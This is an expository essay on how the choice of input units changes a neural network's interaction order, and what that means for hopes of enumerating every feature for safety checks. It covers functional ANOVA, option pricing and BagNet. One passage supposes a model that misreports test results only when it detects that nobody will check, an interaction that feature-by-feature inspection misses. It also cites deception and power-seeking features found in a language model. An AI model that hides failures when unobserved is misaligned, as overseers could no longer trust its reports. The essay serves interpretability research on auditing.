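# How the choice of input units changes a neural network's interaction order

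## What interaction order is and why it matters for enumerating a model's behaviour

The interaction order of a model is the largest number of inputs that the model combines in any single part of its output. A model of order one is a sum of contributions, one from each input, and each contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs. Statisticians like such models because a person can read them one piece at a time. AI safety researchers care for a related reason: if the parts of a model act separately, somebody could in principle check them separately, and a complete check would support a claim about what the model will never do.

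A model's interaction order depends on what counts as an input. Consider an image classifier that cuts a photograph into small square patches, scores each patch for "dog" and adds up the scores, which is roughly how BagNet works. People call such a classifier order one because they treat each patch as a single input. But a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds 3,072 numbers, and the deep network that scores the patch can combine them in almost any way. If the inputs are pixel values, the same classifier can therefore have order 3,072. Both counts are correct, so calling a model "low-order" has a definite meaning only if the input units are specified.

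### Units, terms and order

A *unit* is one of the items whose interactions are counted, such as a pixel value, a patch, a character, a word or something the network has learned. The *raw input* is what the system first receives, such as pixel values or characters. An *encoder* is the function that divides or recodes the raw input into units, and a *representation* is the full set of those units. A *term* is one summand of the model's output and depends on a stated set of units. An *additive model* is a sum of terms that each depend on one unit, usually plus a constant.

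Two units interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, use a criterion that goes back to the statisticians Friedman and Popescu. If unit *j* interacts with nothing, the model splits into two functions, one of unit *j* alone and one of everything else:

f(x) = h(xⱼ) + g(all other units)

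A model that predicts bicycle rentals is an example of one that can't be split into a separate effect for each input unit. The hour of the day has one effect on working days and a different effect on days off, so adding a fixed working-day adjustment to an hourly curve can't reproduce the predictions. The model needs a term that depends on both units together.

To turn this into a count one needs a rule for writing the sum, because the same function has many. Nothing stops a perverse author from presenting x₁ + x₂ as a single two-unit term. The standard rule is the functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance", though this is not the significance test of that name). It expresses a model as

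f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)

where f₀ is a constant, the first sum runs over single units, the second over pairs, and so on up to one term in all *n* units. Each term has to exclude everything that smaller terms could express. Orthogonality enforces this: two terms are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the distribution of inputs. The *interaction order* is then the number of units in the largest term that does not vanish.

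When the units are independent, each term has an explicit formula, which *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces to Hoeffding (1948). The constant is the average output. The term for unit 1 is the average output given the value of unit 1, minus the constant. The term for units 1 and 2 is the average output given both values, minus the two one-unit terms and the constant. Terms for more units follow the same pattern.

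Suppose an alarm sounds only if two switches are both on. Write each switch as 0 or 1, so that the output is x₁x₂, and let each switch be on half the time, independently of the other. The recipe gives

x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

and the alarm has order two, because the last term does not vanish. What may be surprising is how much of the alarm's behaviour the one-unit terms pick up. They account for two thirds of the variance in the output, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third.

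Those shares depend on how often people use the switches. If each switch is on 90% of the time, the interaction's share falls to about 5%. If each is on 10% of the time, it rises to about 82%. The wiring and the order are the same in all three cases. As long as every combination of values can occur, the input distribution affects the size of the terms but not the order. Order suits safety claims because it is a property of the function. But it counts every term, however tiny, and a trained network over pixels will almost always have tiny terms of very high order. In practice, people therefore ask how well a low-order model approximates the network, and the answer depends on the input distribution.

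Dependence between units causes a worse problem. If the two switches always agree, x₁x₂ equals x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 on every input that occurs. The alarm then looks like an order-one model, and there is no fact about which switch the output should be attributed to. Most real cases fall between switches that are independent and switches that always agree. For these, statisticians use a weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be orthogonal to every function of a strict subset of its units. The term for units 1 and 2 must be orthogonal to any function of unit 1 alone or unit 2 alone, but the terms for unit 1 and unit 2 need not be orthogonal to each other. As a result, the variances of the terms need not add up to the variance of the output, and the simple averaging recipe no longer isolates interactions.

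The decomposition is still unique under this weaker condition if, as Ferrere and colleagues assume, the inputs fill a box and their probability density is bounded above and stays above some positive number everywhere in it. Photographs probably don't meet these conditions, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and most arrays of pixel values look like static that no camera would produce. So a network's order over the images that occur may be lower than its order over all the images that someone could feed it, and the low-order description may fail on the unusual inputs that a safety case must cover.

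On easier data, Ferrere and colleagues find that one-unit and two-unit terms often capture most of the variance of a model's output across the datasets they tried. But these datasets are tables, and the units are columns that someone had already chosen. Functional ANOVA takes its coordinates as given and can't assess whether they were a good choice.

Interaction order also depends on the scale of the output. If a model multiplies two positive quantities, each computed from a different unit, its output has order two, but the logarithm of that output is a sum and has order one. For a classifier, order refers to the *logit*, the model's score for a class before conversion to a probability, unless stated otherwise. Patch scores add up on the logit scale, and converting to a probability would by itself make every patch interact with every other.

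### The argument for listing everything

The hope of checking a network part by part can be traced fairly clearly to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In that paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". Ordinary testing cannot provide this because it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, so they proposed examining the model's internals instead.

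Elhage and colleagues start from the *feature*, a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). Someone who could list every feature could make claims about all of them. They call this a significant step towards saying that "certain types of circuits don't exist", where a circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they compute something. They also hoped that a full list would expose "unknown unknowns", problems for which nobody had designed a test, because the list would in a sense cover the whole network.

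Superposition is the obstacle to enumerating a network's features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. If there were no superposition and the features lined up with neurons, one could list the features by listing the neurons. With superposition, one neuron responds to several unrelated things, so listing the neurons doesn't identify the features. Elhage and colleagues therefore call any method that would let people enumerate the features a "solution to superposition".

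For interaction order, the most important part of the argument is a footnote. A complete list of features makes it easy to show that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature. Elhage and colleagues suggest it would be better to show that all such features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z", because they expect a model that needs to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour as well. A model that can follow the plot of a crime novel, for instance, presumably represents lying in some way.

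Later findings in a much larger model support the footnote. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code, and finds that such features influence what the model writes. The claim that there is no deception feature therefore looks untenable for that model. The study also warns against treating the mere existence of these features as new evidence about how dangerous models are, and suggests that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits they take part in.

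Chris Olah, a co-author of the superposition paper, restated the aim the following year in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim that safety calls for. He notes that this fits badly with normal machine learning, which deals in average performance over a distribution. Such a claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in training. He thinks that if researchers could solve superposition and scale their methods to large models, a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

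The earliest use of "enumerative safety" found so far is in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, which the interpretability team of the London company Conjecture posted on 16 November 2022, two months after the superposition paper. The post attributes the hope to researchers at Anthropic and puts the term in quotation marks, which suggests that people were already using it in conversation. In the modest version it describes, one could state that no feature in the network violates some rule. In the ambitious version, one could state that no feature with one property takes part in a circuit that violates another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes enumerative safety as an explanation of a model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features, which would guarantee that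 the model will not behave dangerously. The paper calls this an ambitious dream. Its definition requires an explanation of the computations as well as a list of features, and interaction order matters for explaining the computations.

### Why the count depends on the order

Olah argues that people need features because the space of possible activations is far too large to search, so they have to break it into parts they can "reason about independently". Whether they can do so depends on how the model combines the features. If the logit that matters is a sum of one-feature terms, a person can bound it by finding how far each feature can push it and adding up the worst cases, without checking combinations of features.

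Now suppose that the model misreports its results only if two features are active together, one for "nobody will check this" and one for "the test failed". Each feature has innocent uses, and an inspector who studies how the output responds to either one, with the other switched off, finds nothing wrong. The misreporting comes from a two-unit interaction term. The footnote makes the same point in different terms. A circuit adds an interaction if it responds to a conjunction of features, but not if it merely passes one feature along to the output. A claim about which circuits a feature takes part in is therefore largely a claim about which other features it acts together with.

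The number of possible terms grows quickly with order. Among *n* units there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 1,000 units, with an inspector who spends one minute on each term and never sleeps, the figures are these:

| Units in the term | Possible terms | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 2 | 499,500 | 347 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 316 years |
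| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | about 78,800 years |

A team of people or AI systems could examine every pair among 1,000 features. Examining every triple would be a lot of work even with automation, and 1,000 is a small number of features for a language model.

The table overstates the work if most of the possible terms are zero, and in many models most of them may be close to zero. But to argue that a model never behaves a certain way, we need a reason to believe that the unexamined terms are zero, and a sample of harmless terms is not enough. The model's design sometimes provides that reason. For example, the patch classifier scores each patch separately and then adds the scores, so every term that spans two patches must be zero. An ordinary network's design does not guarantee this for pairs of features.

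This is why a low order, especially order one, appeals to someone who wants to enumerate a model's behaviour. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that each term takes a minute to check. A term in one number is a curve, which a person can take in at a glance, but a term in one patch is a function of 3,072 numbers with a deep network inside it, and it still counts as one term. Elhage and colleagues note that in their own framework, whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Interaction order similarly depends on what you consider to be the units, so anyone who reports that a model needs only 1,000 checks still has to explain what the 1,000 units are.

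## How regrouping or recoding the inputs changes the order

The simplest way to change a model's units is to group them, for example by combining pixels into patches or characters into words. Grouping never raises the interaction order, and the size of the groups limits how far the order can fall. An encoder that computes new units from the old ones can raise or lower the order, and an unrestricted encoder can reduce any function to order one.

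### Grouping units into blocks

Divide the fine units, such as pixel values, into blocks of at most *b* units each. If a function has order *m* over the fine units and order *k* over the blocks, then

m/b ≤ k ≤ m

Since *k* is a whole number, it is at least m/b rounded up. The left-hand inequality also gives m ≤ kb, so a function of order *k* over the blocks has order at most *kb* over the fine units.

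The proof uses the fact that a function has order at most *r* if it is a sum of pieces that each depend on at most *r* units, even if the pieces aren't orthogonal. The functional ANOVA decomposition of each piece has no terms containing units that the piece doesn't depend on, so every term has at most *r* units. Adding these decompositions together can't create larger terms.

The upper limit follows from the decomposition over the fine units. Each term depends on at most *m* fine units, which lie in at most *m* blocks, so k ≤ m. The lower limit follows from the decomposition over the blocks. Each term depends on at most *k* blocks, which hold at most *kb* fine units, so m ≤ kb.

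Grouping units into blocks can lower a product's order or leave it unchanged. With four units in two blocks, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has order four over the units and order two over the blocks. The product x₁x₃ has order two over both the units and the blocks, because units 1 and 3 are in different blocks. If the blocks are {1, 3} and {2, 4} instead, x₁x₃ has order one over the blocks, because both units are in the same block.

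For the patch classifier, b = 3,072 and k = 1, so its order over pixel values can be anything from 1 to 3,072. If it also had terms for pairs of patches, the limit would be 6,144. The architecture sets only the range, and a trained classifier's order within it depends on what the patch-scoring network has learned.

Grouping inputs reduces the number of terms but makes each term larger. For example, 1,000 units that are each on or off form 499,500 pairs. The term for each pair is a table with four entries, so the pairwise terms contain about 2 million numbers in total. Grouping the units into 100 blocks of ten leaves only 4,950 pairs of blocks, but the term for each pair is a table with 2²⁰ entries. The total is then about 5.2 billion numbers, roughly 2,600 times as many as without grouping.

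### Rotating the units

A rotation keeps the number of units the same and loses no information, but each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones. This can turn a product into squares:

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

The function has order two over x₁ and x₂, but order one over their sum and difference. Rotating the inputs can also create interactions. With u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the one-unit function x₁² becomes u²/2 + uv + v²/2, which has order two over u and v.

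These counts are least ambiguous when the units are independent both before and after the rotation. Independent normal variables with equal variance have this property, because they stay independent under every rotation. The two alarm switches in the previous section do not have it. If s is the number of switches that are on and t is the difference x₁ − x₂, the alarm equals both (s² − t²)/4 and s(s − 1)/2 on all four inputs. Both formulas are additive over s and t, but only the first includes t, so t's contribution is not uniquely determined.

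How much a rotation can matter is clearest in a larger example. Let x₁, …, x_d be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1) and let

f = (x₁ + … + x_d)² = Σ xᵢ² + 2 Σ xᵢxⱼ

where the second sum runs over pairs. The decomposition has the constant d, then d one-unit terms xᵢ² − 1 with variance 2 each, then d(d − 1)/2 two-unit terms 2xᵢxⱼ with variance 4 each. The one-unit terms add up to a variance of 2d and the two-unit terms to 2d(d − 1), so the total is 2d². One-unit terms therefore carry 1/d of the variance, which is 1% for d = 100. Anyone who fitted an additive model to these hundred inputs would conclude that f consists almost entirely of interactions.

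If we rotate the inputs so that the first new unit is z = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d, which is also standard normal, then f = dz². A single one-unit term accounts for all the variance, and f does not depend on the other 99 units.

The same method works for any function that depends on its inputs only through *m* weighted sums. Irrgeher and Leobacher (2018) give the steps in *Fast orthogonal transforms for multi-level quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, building on a result of Wang and Sloan. A reflection lines up the first weighted sum with the first axis, a second reflection lines up the remaining part of the second sum with the second axis while leaving the first axis fixed, and so on. After at most *m* reflections, the function depends on at most *m* units, so its order is at most *m*, however many inputs it has.

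A rotation of the inputs can't always reduce the order to one. Every quadratic function has a rotation that makes it additive, because some rotation diagonalises the symmetric matrix of its coefficients. But no rotation makes x₁x₂x₃ additive. Rotating x₁ and x₂ turns it into (u²x₃ − v²x₃)/2, which still has order two. The mixed second derivatives of an additive function are zero, so the same rotation would have to diagonalise the matrix of second derivatives at every point. That is possible only if the matrices at different points commute (give the same product in either order), and for x₁x₂x₃ the matrices at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) don't.

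Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, had to deal with rotations when they studied how long a network takes to learn a function by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. They measure difficulty by the *leap*. For normally distributed inputs, they write the function as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials, which are one-variable polynomials uncorrelated with each other under the normal distribution. They then add the products one at a time, in the sequence that makes the leap smallest. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates added in any step, counting each new coordinate as many times as its degree. They conjecture that training time with *d* inputs grows roughly like *d* to the power of the leap, or like *d*² if the leap is one.

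In one of their examples, the Hermite polynomial of degree k in the single coordinate z₁ and the product z₁z₂…z_k both have leap k, although the first has interaction order 1 and the second has order k. The leaps match because leap counts degree as well as the number of coordinates. This seems right for a learner that doesn't know the axes in advance, since the same polynomial taken along a diagonal of k coordinates contains the product z₁z₂…z_k in its expansion.

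Leap still depends on the rotation. In the function z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂, each step brings in one new coordinate, so the leap is one. In the rotated units, the same function is √2u + (u² − v²)/2. Because v appears only as a square, it counts twice when it enters, and the leap is two. For normally distributed inputs, Abbe and colleagues therefore propose the rotation-invariant *isotropic leap*, the largest leap over all rotations. It suits their networks because the initial weights have no preferred direction, so a convenient set of axes gives the networks no advantage.

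One could define a worst-case interaction order in the same way, and it would no longer depend on the rotation. But it would give x₁² order two, because some rotation of x₁² has an interaction. The worst case over rotations also doesn't show whether good units exist, which is what someone hoping to read a model one unit at a time wants to know.

### Recoding bits

Rotations produce only weighted sums. An encoder that can compute any function has much more freedom to change the order, as strings of bits show. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the *parity* of *n* bits is their product x₁x₂…xₙ, which indicates whether the number of −1s is even or odd. When all strings are equally likely, parity has order *n*. Flipping any bit flips the parity, so knowing all the other bits gives no information about it, and every term involving fewer than *n* bits is zero.

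Now replace the bits by running parities:

p₁ = x₁, p₂ = x₁x₂, …, pₙ = x₁x₂…xₙ

Nothing is lost, because xᵢ = pᵢ₋₁pᵢ for every bit after the first. The running parities are also independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so they are as respectable a set of units as the bits were. The parity of the whole string is now the single unit pₙ, with order one. A single original bit, apart from the first, has gone from order one to order two. For eight bits, some functions gain and others lose:

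| Function | Order over bits | Order over running parities |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ (parity) | 8 | 1 |
| x₃x₄x₅ | 3 | 2 |
| x₅ | 1 | 2 |
| x₂x₄x₆x₈ | 4 | 8 |

Recoding bits into the same number of bits without losing information cannot lower the interaction order of some functions without raising the order of others. A function of eight bits is a list of 256 numbers, one for each string, and the recoding only relabels the strings. Nine numbers determine an additive function, a constant and one weight per bit, whether the units are the original bits or their running parities. The additive functions therefore form a space of the same dimension before and after recoding, so if some function becomes additive, another must stop being additive. The same holds for functions of order at most two, three or any other number.

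Recoding moves complexity into other functions and into the encoder rather than removing it. The unit p₈ depends on all eight bits, so the parity still has order eight in terms of the raw input, even if the encoder computes it in a chain of two-bit steps.

### When every function is additive

The trade-off depends on replacing *n* bits with *n* bits. An encoder that can produce richer units can avoid it. For example, if a string of eight bits is treated as one unit with 256 possible values, every function of the string has order one. More generally, for any function *f* on any inputs, the encoder can compute f(x) and supply it as a coordinate. *f* is then additive in that coordinate, and the model only has to copy it to the output.

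This may look like a cheat that needs a new encoder for every function. A theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957, following work by his student Vladimir Arnold, shows that a single encoder can serve all continuous functions at once. For every *n* ≥ 2 there are continuous functions φ_{q,p} from [0, 1] to the real numbers such that every continuous function *f* on the cube [0, 1]ⁿ has the form

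f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_{q=0}^{2n} Φ_q( φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,n}(xₙ) )

where each Φ_q is a continuous function of one real variable. Only the outer functions Φ_q depend on *f*. The inner functions are the same for all *f*.

The encoder computes 2n + 1 units from n inputs, and each unit is a sum of one-input functions. Every continuous function of the inputs is additive over these units. For a patch of 3,072 pixel values, 6,145 units are enough to give every continuous patch classifier order one, so we learn nothing about a particular classifier by finding that it has order one over them.

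The inner functions are continuous, but they can't all be smooth. Anatoli Vitushkin showed that the theorem fails if they must be continuously differentiable. The usual constructions give inner functions with detail at every scale, somewhat like a fractal, and the outer functions tend to be rough as well. Plotting the one-unit terms would give 6,145 curves, and a reader would probably understand none of them. The units also depend heavily on one another, because 6,145 numbers computed from 3,072 can't vary freely, so the terms need not be unique.

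Nobody trains a network to use an encoder like the one in the theorem, but the theorem shows that a low interaction order over computed units restricts a model only if the encoder is also restricted.

### One price in several coordinate systems

People who price financial options encountered the same dependence on units in practice. The price of an option is an average payoff over many possible paths of a share price. If a path has *D* time steps, a computer can build it from *D* independent normal variables, so the price is an integral over those variables. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation draws their values at random. Quasi-Monte Carlo uses points that fill the space more evenly, and often needs far fewer of them when the payoff has mostly low-order terms or depends mainly on a few of the variables.

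There are several ways to turn the numbers into a path. The standard construction uses one number for each time step. The Brownian bridge uses the first number to set the end of the path, the second to set the midpoint, and later numbers to fill in finer detail. The PCA (principal component analysis) construction uses the first number to scale the pattern of movement with the largest variance, the second to scale the pattern with the next largest, and so on. Irrgeher and Leobacher, who credit the observation to Papageorgiou, explain that every linear construction is the standard one with a rotation applied to the numbers first. The paths have the same probabilities in each case, so the option has the same price.

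The interactions differ a great deal. Bianchetti, Kucherenko and Scoleri (2015), in *Pricing and Risk Management with High-Dimensional Quasi Monte Carlo*, measured how much of the variance comes from one-unit terms for several options with 32 time steps. Vega, in the last row, is how sensitive the option's price is to the share's volatility.

| Quantity | What the payoff depends on | One-unit share, standard | One-unit share, bridge |
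|---|---|---|---|
| European call, price | The final share price | 68% | 100% |
| Asian call, price | The average share price | 71% | 88% |
| Double knock-out call, price | The final share price, if the path stays between two barriers | 22% | 70% |
| Cliquet, price | The sum of the capped gains at each step | 100% | 89% |
| Cliquet, vega | The same sum | 100% | 32% |

The European call behaves like the squared sum above, because its payoff depends on the total of all 32 numbers and the bridge makes that total a single unit. For the cliquet, the bridge creates interactions instead. The payoff adds up the gains from each step, and under the standard construction each gain comes from one number. The bridge builds each step out of several numbers, so those numbers interact.

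These differences affected how many paths were needed to price each option to within 0.1% with quasi-Monte Carlo points. The bridge needed about a twentieth as many paths as the standard construction for the European call, but about ten times as many for the cliquet.

The usual summary in this field is *effective dimension*, which Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen introduced in 1997 with two definitions. He and Wang (2019), in *An integrated quasi-Monte Carlo method for handling high dimensional problems with discontinuities*, use a threshold of 99% for both. In the *superposition sense*, effective dimension is the smallest *r* such that the terms involving at most *r* units account for 99% of the variance. In the *truncation sense*, it is the smallest *r* such that the terms involving only the first *r* units account for 99% of the variance. Both are still in use. For example, *High-Dimensional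 Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) presents a separate algorithm for each.

Effective dimension measures interaction order only in the superposition sense, which ignores up to 1% of the variance. A sum of 100 independent units with equal variance has effective dimension 1 in the superposition sense and 99 in the truncation sense. Bianchetti and colleagues point out that changing the sequence of the units can change the truncation dimension but not the superposition dimension. A rotation can change both, as in the cliquet example.

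He and Wang report both the share of variance carried by one-unit terms and the truncation dimension. They took a binary Asian option with 128 time steps, which pays a fixed amount if the average price is above a threshold, and smoothed out the jump in its payoff. Under the standard construction, one-unit terms carried 73.26% of the variance and the truncation dimension was 109. A rotation tailored to the option raised the share to 99.85% and lowered the truncation dimension to 1. For a barrier option, which is worthless if the share price ever falls too low, the tailored rotation raised the one-unit terms' share of the variance from 52.85% to 84.59%, but lowered the truncation dimension only from 127 to 119. The barrier option's payoff became more nearly additive but still depended on almost all the units.

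No construction is best for every payoff. Irrgeher and Leobacher report a counterexample by Papageorgiou, an option for which the bridge and PCA constructions both do much worse than the standard one. It concerns integration accuracy, which order alone doesn't determine. Liu (2023), in *Conditional Quasi-Monte Carlo with Constrained Active Subspaces*, explains that the standard construction can do better for some digital options, which pay a fixed amount or nothing, because it keeps the jumps in the payoff parallel to the axes. Case (2025), in *Confidence intervals for empirical convergence rates of randomised quasi-Monte Carlo*, also gives an example in which a low effective dimension doesn't lead to fast convergence.

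Case also criticises a common benchmark, a call option on the geometric average of several assets, because the number of assets makes the problem look harder than it is. However many assets there are, the payoff depends on a single weighted sum of the normally distributed numbers, so one rotation reduces it to a one-unit function. For options on several assets, PCA may not determine a unique rotation, because some directions can have equal variance. Case finds that the arbitrary choice among them can change the measured rate of convergence.

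### What a "representation-independent" order is independent of

The function x₁x₂ has interaction order two over one set of independent normal units and order one over another. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) write in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* that functional ANOVA gives interaction order a "representation-independent" definition. This claim would be false if "representation" meant the choice of units.

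The paper uses "representation" to mean a particular choice of constant, base functions and gates in its models, which predict one time series from the recent past of several others. Each source series contributes a base function, and other series can scale that contribution through multiplicative gates. In air-quality data from Beijing, for instance, temperature appears to scale the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone. Many representations give the same predictions, since one can double a base function and halve its gate, or add a gate that always equals one. Functional ANOVA works on the finished function, so the order is the same whichever representation a training run finds. The claim is correct in this sense of the word, which keeps the variables fixed.

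The paper's variables are already blocks, because each series enters as a group of its most recent values. In the tests on artificial data, each block holds two values. One gate depends on both values of its series and scales a base function that depends on a single value of another series. Kuskova and colleagues count this as one variable modulating another, which is an interaction of two units. Over the individual values, it can have order three, which is within the grouping bound of four.

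Correlated inputs weaken the claim further. If x₃ always equals x₁, then x₁x₂x₃ equals x₁²x₂ on every input that occurs, so you can't tell from the data whether the order is three or two. Even when the inputs aren't identical, strong correlation makes the orders hard to tell apart. The paper makes these points in its discussion. Its theorems concern when one can recover the gates, and it leaves a full treatment of order to later work.

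The experiments on gates suggest how this failure would look in practice. Kuskova and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two gate variables in artificial data, and at correlations of 0.99 and 1, none of ten runs recovered the right gates. In real data on the volatility of eight stock indices, which move closely together, two training runs agreed on the most important modulator only 44% of the time, although each run picked its own by a clear margin. Even agreement would not have shown that the runs were right, because both can converge on the same wrong answer if the true interaction has a higher order than the model can express.

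## Models that add up evidence from image patches

The patch classifier in the earlier examples is a simplified BagNet, which is a modern version of an older method. Before deep learning, many of the best image classification methods treated a photograph as a bag of *visual words*, which are clusters of similar local details. They counted how often each visual word occurred, ignored where it occurred, and passed the counts to a classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such methods reached a top-5 accuracy of up to 75%, where top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, also ignores where local details occur, but it uses a deep network to learn them.

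### How BagNet scores an image

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. ResNet-50 has many 3 × 3 convolutions, which combine each position with its eight neighbours. Each one enlarges the *receptive field*, the region of the image that can affect a given value. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which use one position at a time. They kept just enough 3 × 3 convolutions to give a final receptive field of *q* × *q* pixels, and built versions with *q* equal to 9, 17 and 33.

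The network computes 2,048 features from each window of *q* × *q* pixels. A linear classifier turns these into one score per class, and the model averages each class's scores over all the windows. The logit for class *c* is therefore

ℓ_c(x) = (1/W) Σ_w g_c(pixels in window w)

where *W* is the number of windows and g_c stands for the deep network and the linear classifier together. The same g_c applies at every position.

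Averaging and the linear classifier are both linear, so they can be applied in either order. A non-linear classifier on the averaged features would still ignore where things are, but it could make the effect of one window depend on the others. Brendel and Bethge illustrate the linear case with a picture of five unconnected wheels, which would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. This is because each wheel contributes the same evidence with or without a frame and saddle.

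BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. The paper's figure for VGG-16, a widely used ordinary network, is 90.1%, presumably also top-5. The correlation between the BagNets' logits and VGG-16's rose with window size, from 0.70 for 9 pixels to 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33.

BagNet adds up scores from image windows, so one can look up which windows contributed most to a class. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of green cucumber in the same picture. Brendel and Bethge also replaced BagNet-33's window scores with zeros and ones, depending on whether each score passed a threshold. For some thresholds, the top-5 accuracy stayed within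 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. Each term can therefore be reduced to a yes or no with a modest loss of accuracy, although computing it still takes a deep network.

### The order of one BagNet over different units

BagNet-33 is a plain sum over its own windows. But its windows overlap, and if the units are square tiles that don't overlap, the same network can have a much higher order:

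| Units | Units in a 224 × 224 image | Highest possible order of BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own overlapping windows | depends on their spacing | 1 (a plain sum) |
| 33-pixel tiles | 49, some cut off at the edge | 4 |
| 16-pixel tiles | 196 | 9 |
| 8-pixel tiles | 784 | 25 |
| Pixels | 50,176 | 1,089 |
| Colour values | 150,528 | 3,267 |

These limits come from counting the tiles that one window can touch. Along one side, a 33-pixel window touches at most ⌈32/t⌉ + 1 tiles of width *t*, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 16-pixel tiles that is three, because the window can cover the last pixel of one tile and all of the next two. Each window's score therefore depends on at most 3 × 3 = 9 tiles, and adding up the scores can't create a term that involves more than nine.

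The 33-pixel tiles are the same size as the windows, but most windows aren't aligned with them. A window that straddles a corner overlaps four tiles, and the deep network can combine all four, so the order over tiles can be as high as four. From that limit alone, the grouping bound in the previous section would allow an order of 4,356 over pixels, the number of pixels in four whole tiles. The true limit is 1,089, because a window contains only that many pixels.

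Order also does not specify where the interacting units are. The 784 tiles of 8 pixels form 306,936 pairs, of which at most 26,520, or about 9%, fit inside a single window. By design, the other pairs cannot interact. In a general model of order 25, any two tiles in the picture could interact.

### Why overlapping windows are awkward units

Two windows at the same height whose left edges are 8 pixels apart share 25 of their 33 columns, so one cannot vary freely while the other stays fixed.

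Suppose a strip of three pixels is covered by two overlapping windows, A containing x₁ and x₂, and B containing x₂ and x₃. The model x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ is a sum over the windows and has order two over the pixels. If we add a term that depends only on x₂, we could assign it to A, to B or partly to each, and the model doesn't determine which. The uniqueness result of Ferrere and colleagues doesn't apply, because it requires every combination of unit values to be possible, and A and B can't have different values for x₂.

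"Order one over the windows" therefore describes how the model can be written, but it still excludes some functions. The product x₁x₃ can't be written as a function of window A plus a function of window B, because any such sum has a mixed second derivative of zero with respect to x₁ and x₃. This makes BagNet's windows much better units than those in Kolmogorov's theorem, which exclude no continuous function.

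Brendel and Bethge state BagNet's additivity in terms of changes to the image, which avoids the problem of units that share pixels. If δ₁, …, δₖ are changes in separate places, then

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁ + … + δₖ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

as long as the changes are more than *q* pixels apart. In words, the joint effect of all the changes equals the sum of their separate effects.

The condition on distance matters because two changes inside one window enter the deep network together, and the network can combine them. If they are far enough apart, each window contains at most one change. The windows then split into those affected by the first change, those affected by the second, and so on, and the total effect is the sum over these groups. A gap of *q* − 1 untouched pixels is already enough, because a window that reached across it would have to be *q* + 1 pixels wide. Two neighbouring tiles have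 no gap at all, so they can interact even when each is as large as a window. (Defences against adversarial patches rely on a related fact, that a small altered area can affect only the windows that overlap it.)

### Isolated and contextualised patches

Each of BagNet's windows is an *isolated part* because the model computes its contribution without using the rest of the image. Many later models also split the logit exactly into patch contributions, but they compute some or all of each contribution from the whole image. A patch vector that already contains information from elsewhere in the image is a *contextualised part*.

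Most of these models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. Each *self-attention* layer updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. An extra classification token usually collects the information used to classify the image. After a few layers, every token can depend on every patch.

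*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) removes much of this mixing. In its Hindered Transformer (HiT), each layer processes the patch tokens separately, so they never exchange information. Only the classification token uses attention, and it goes through no other processing between layers. Its final value is therefore a sum over layers and patches. Because the classifier is linear, its output is also a sum, with one contribution per patch.

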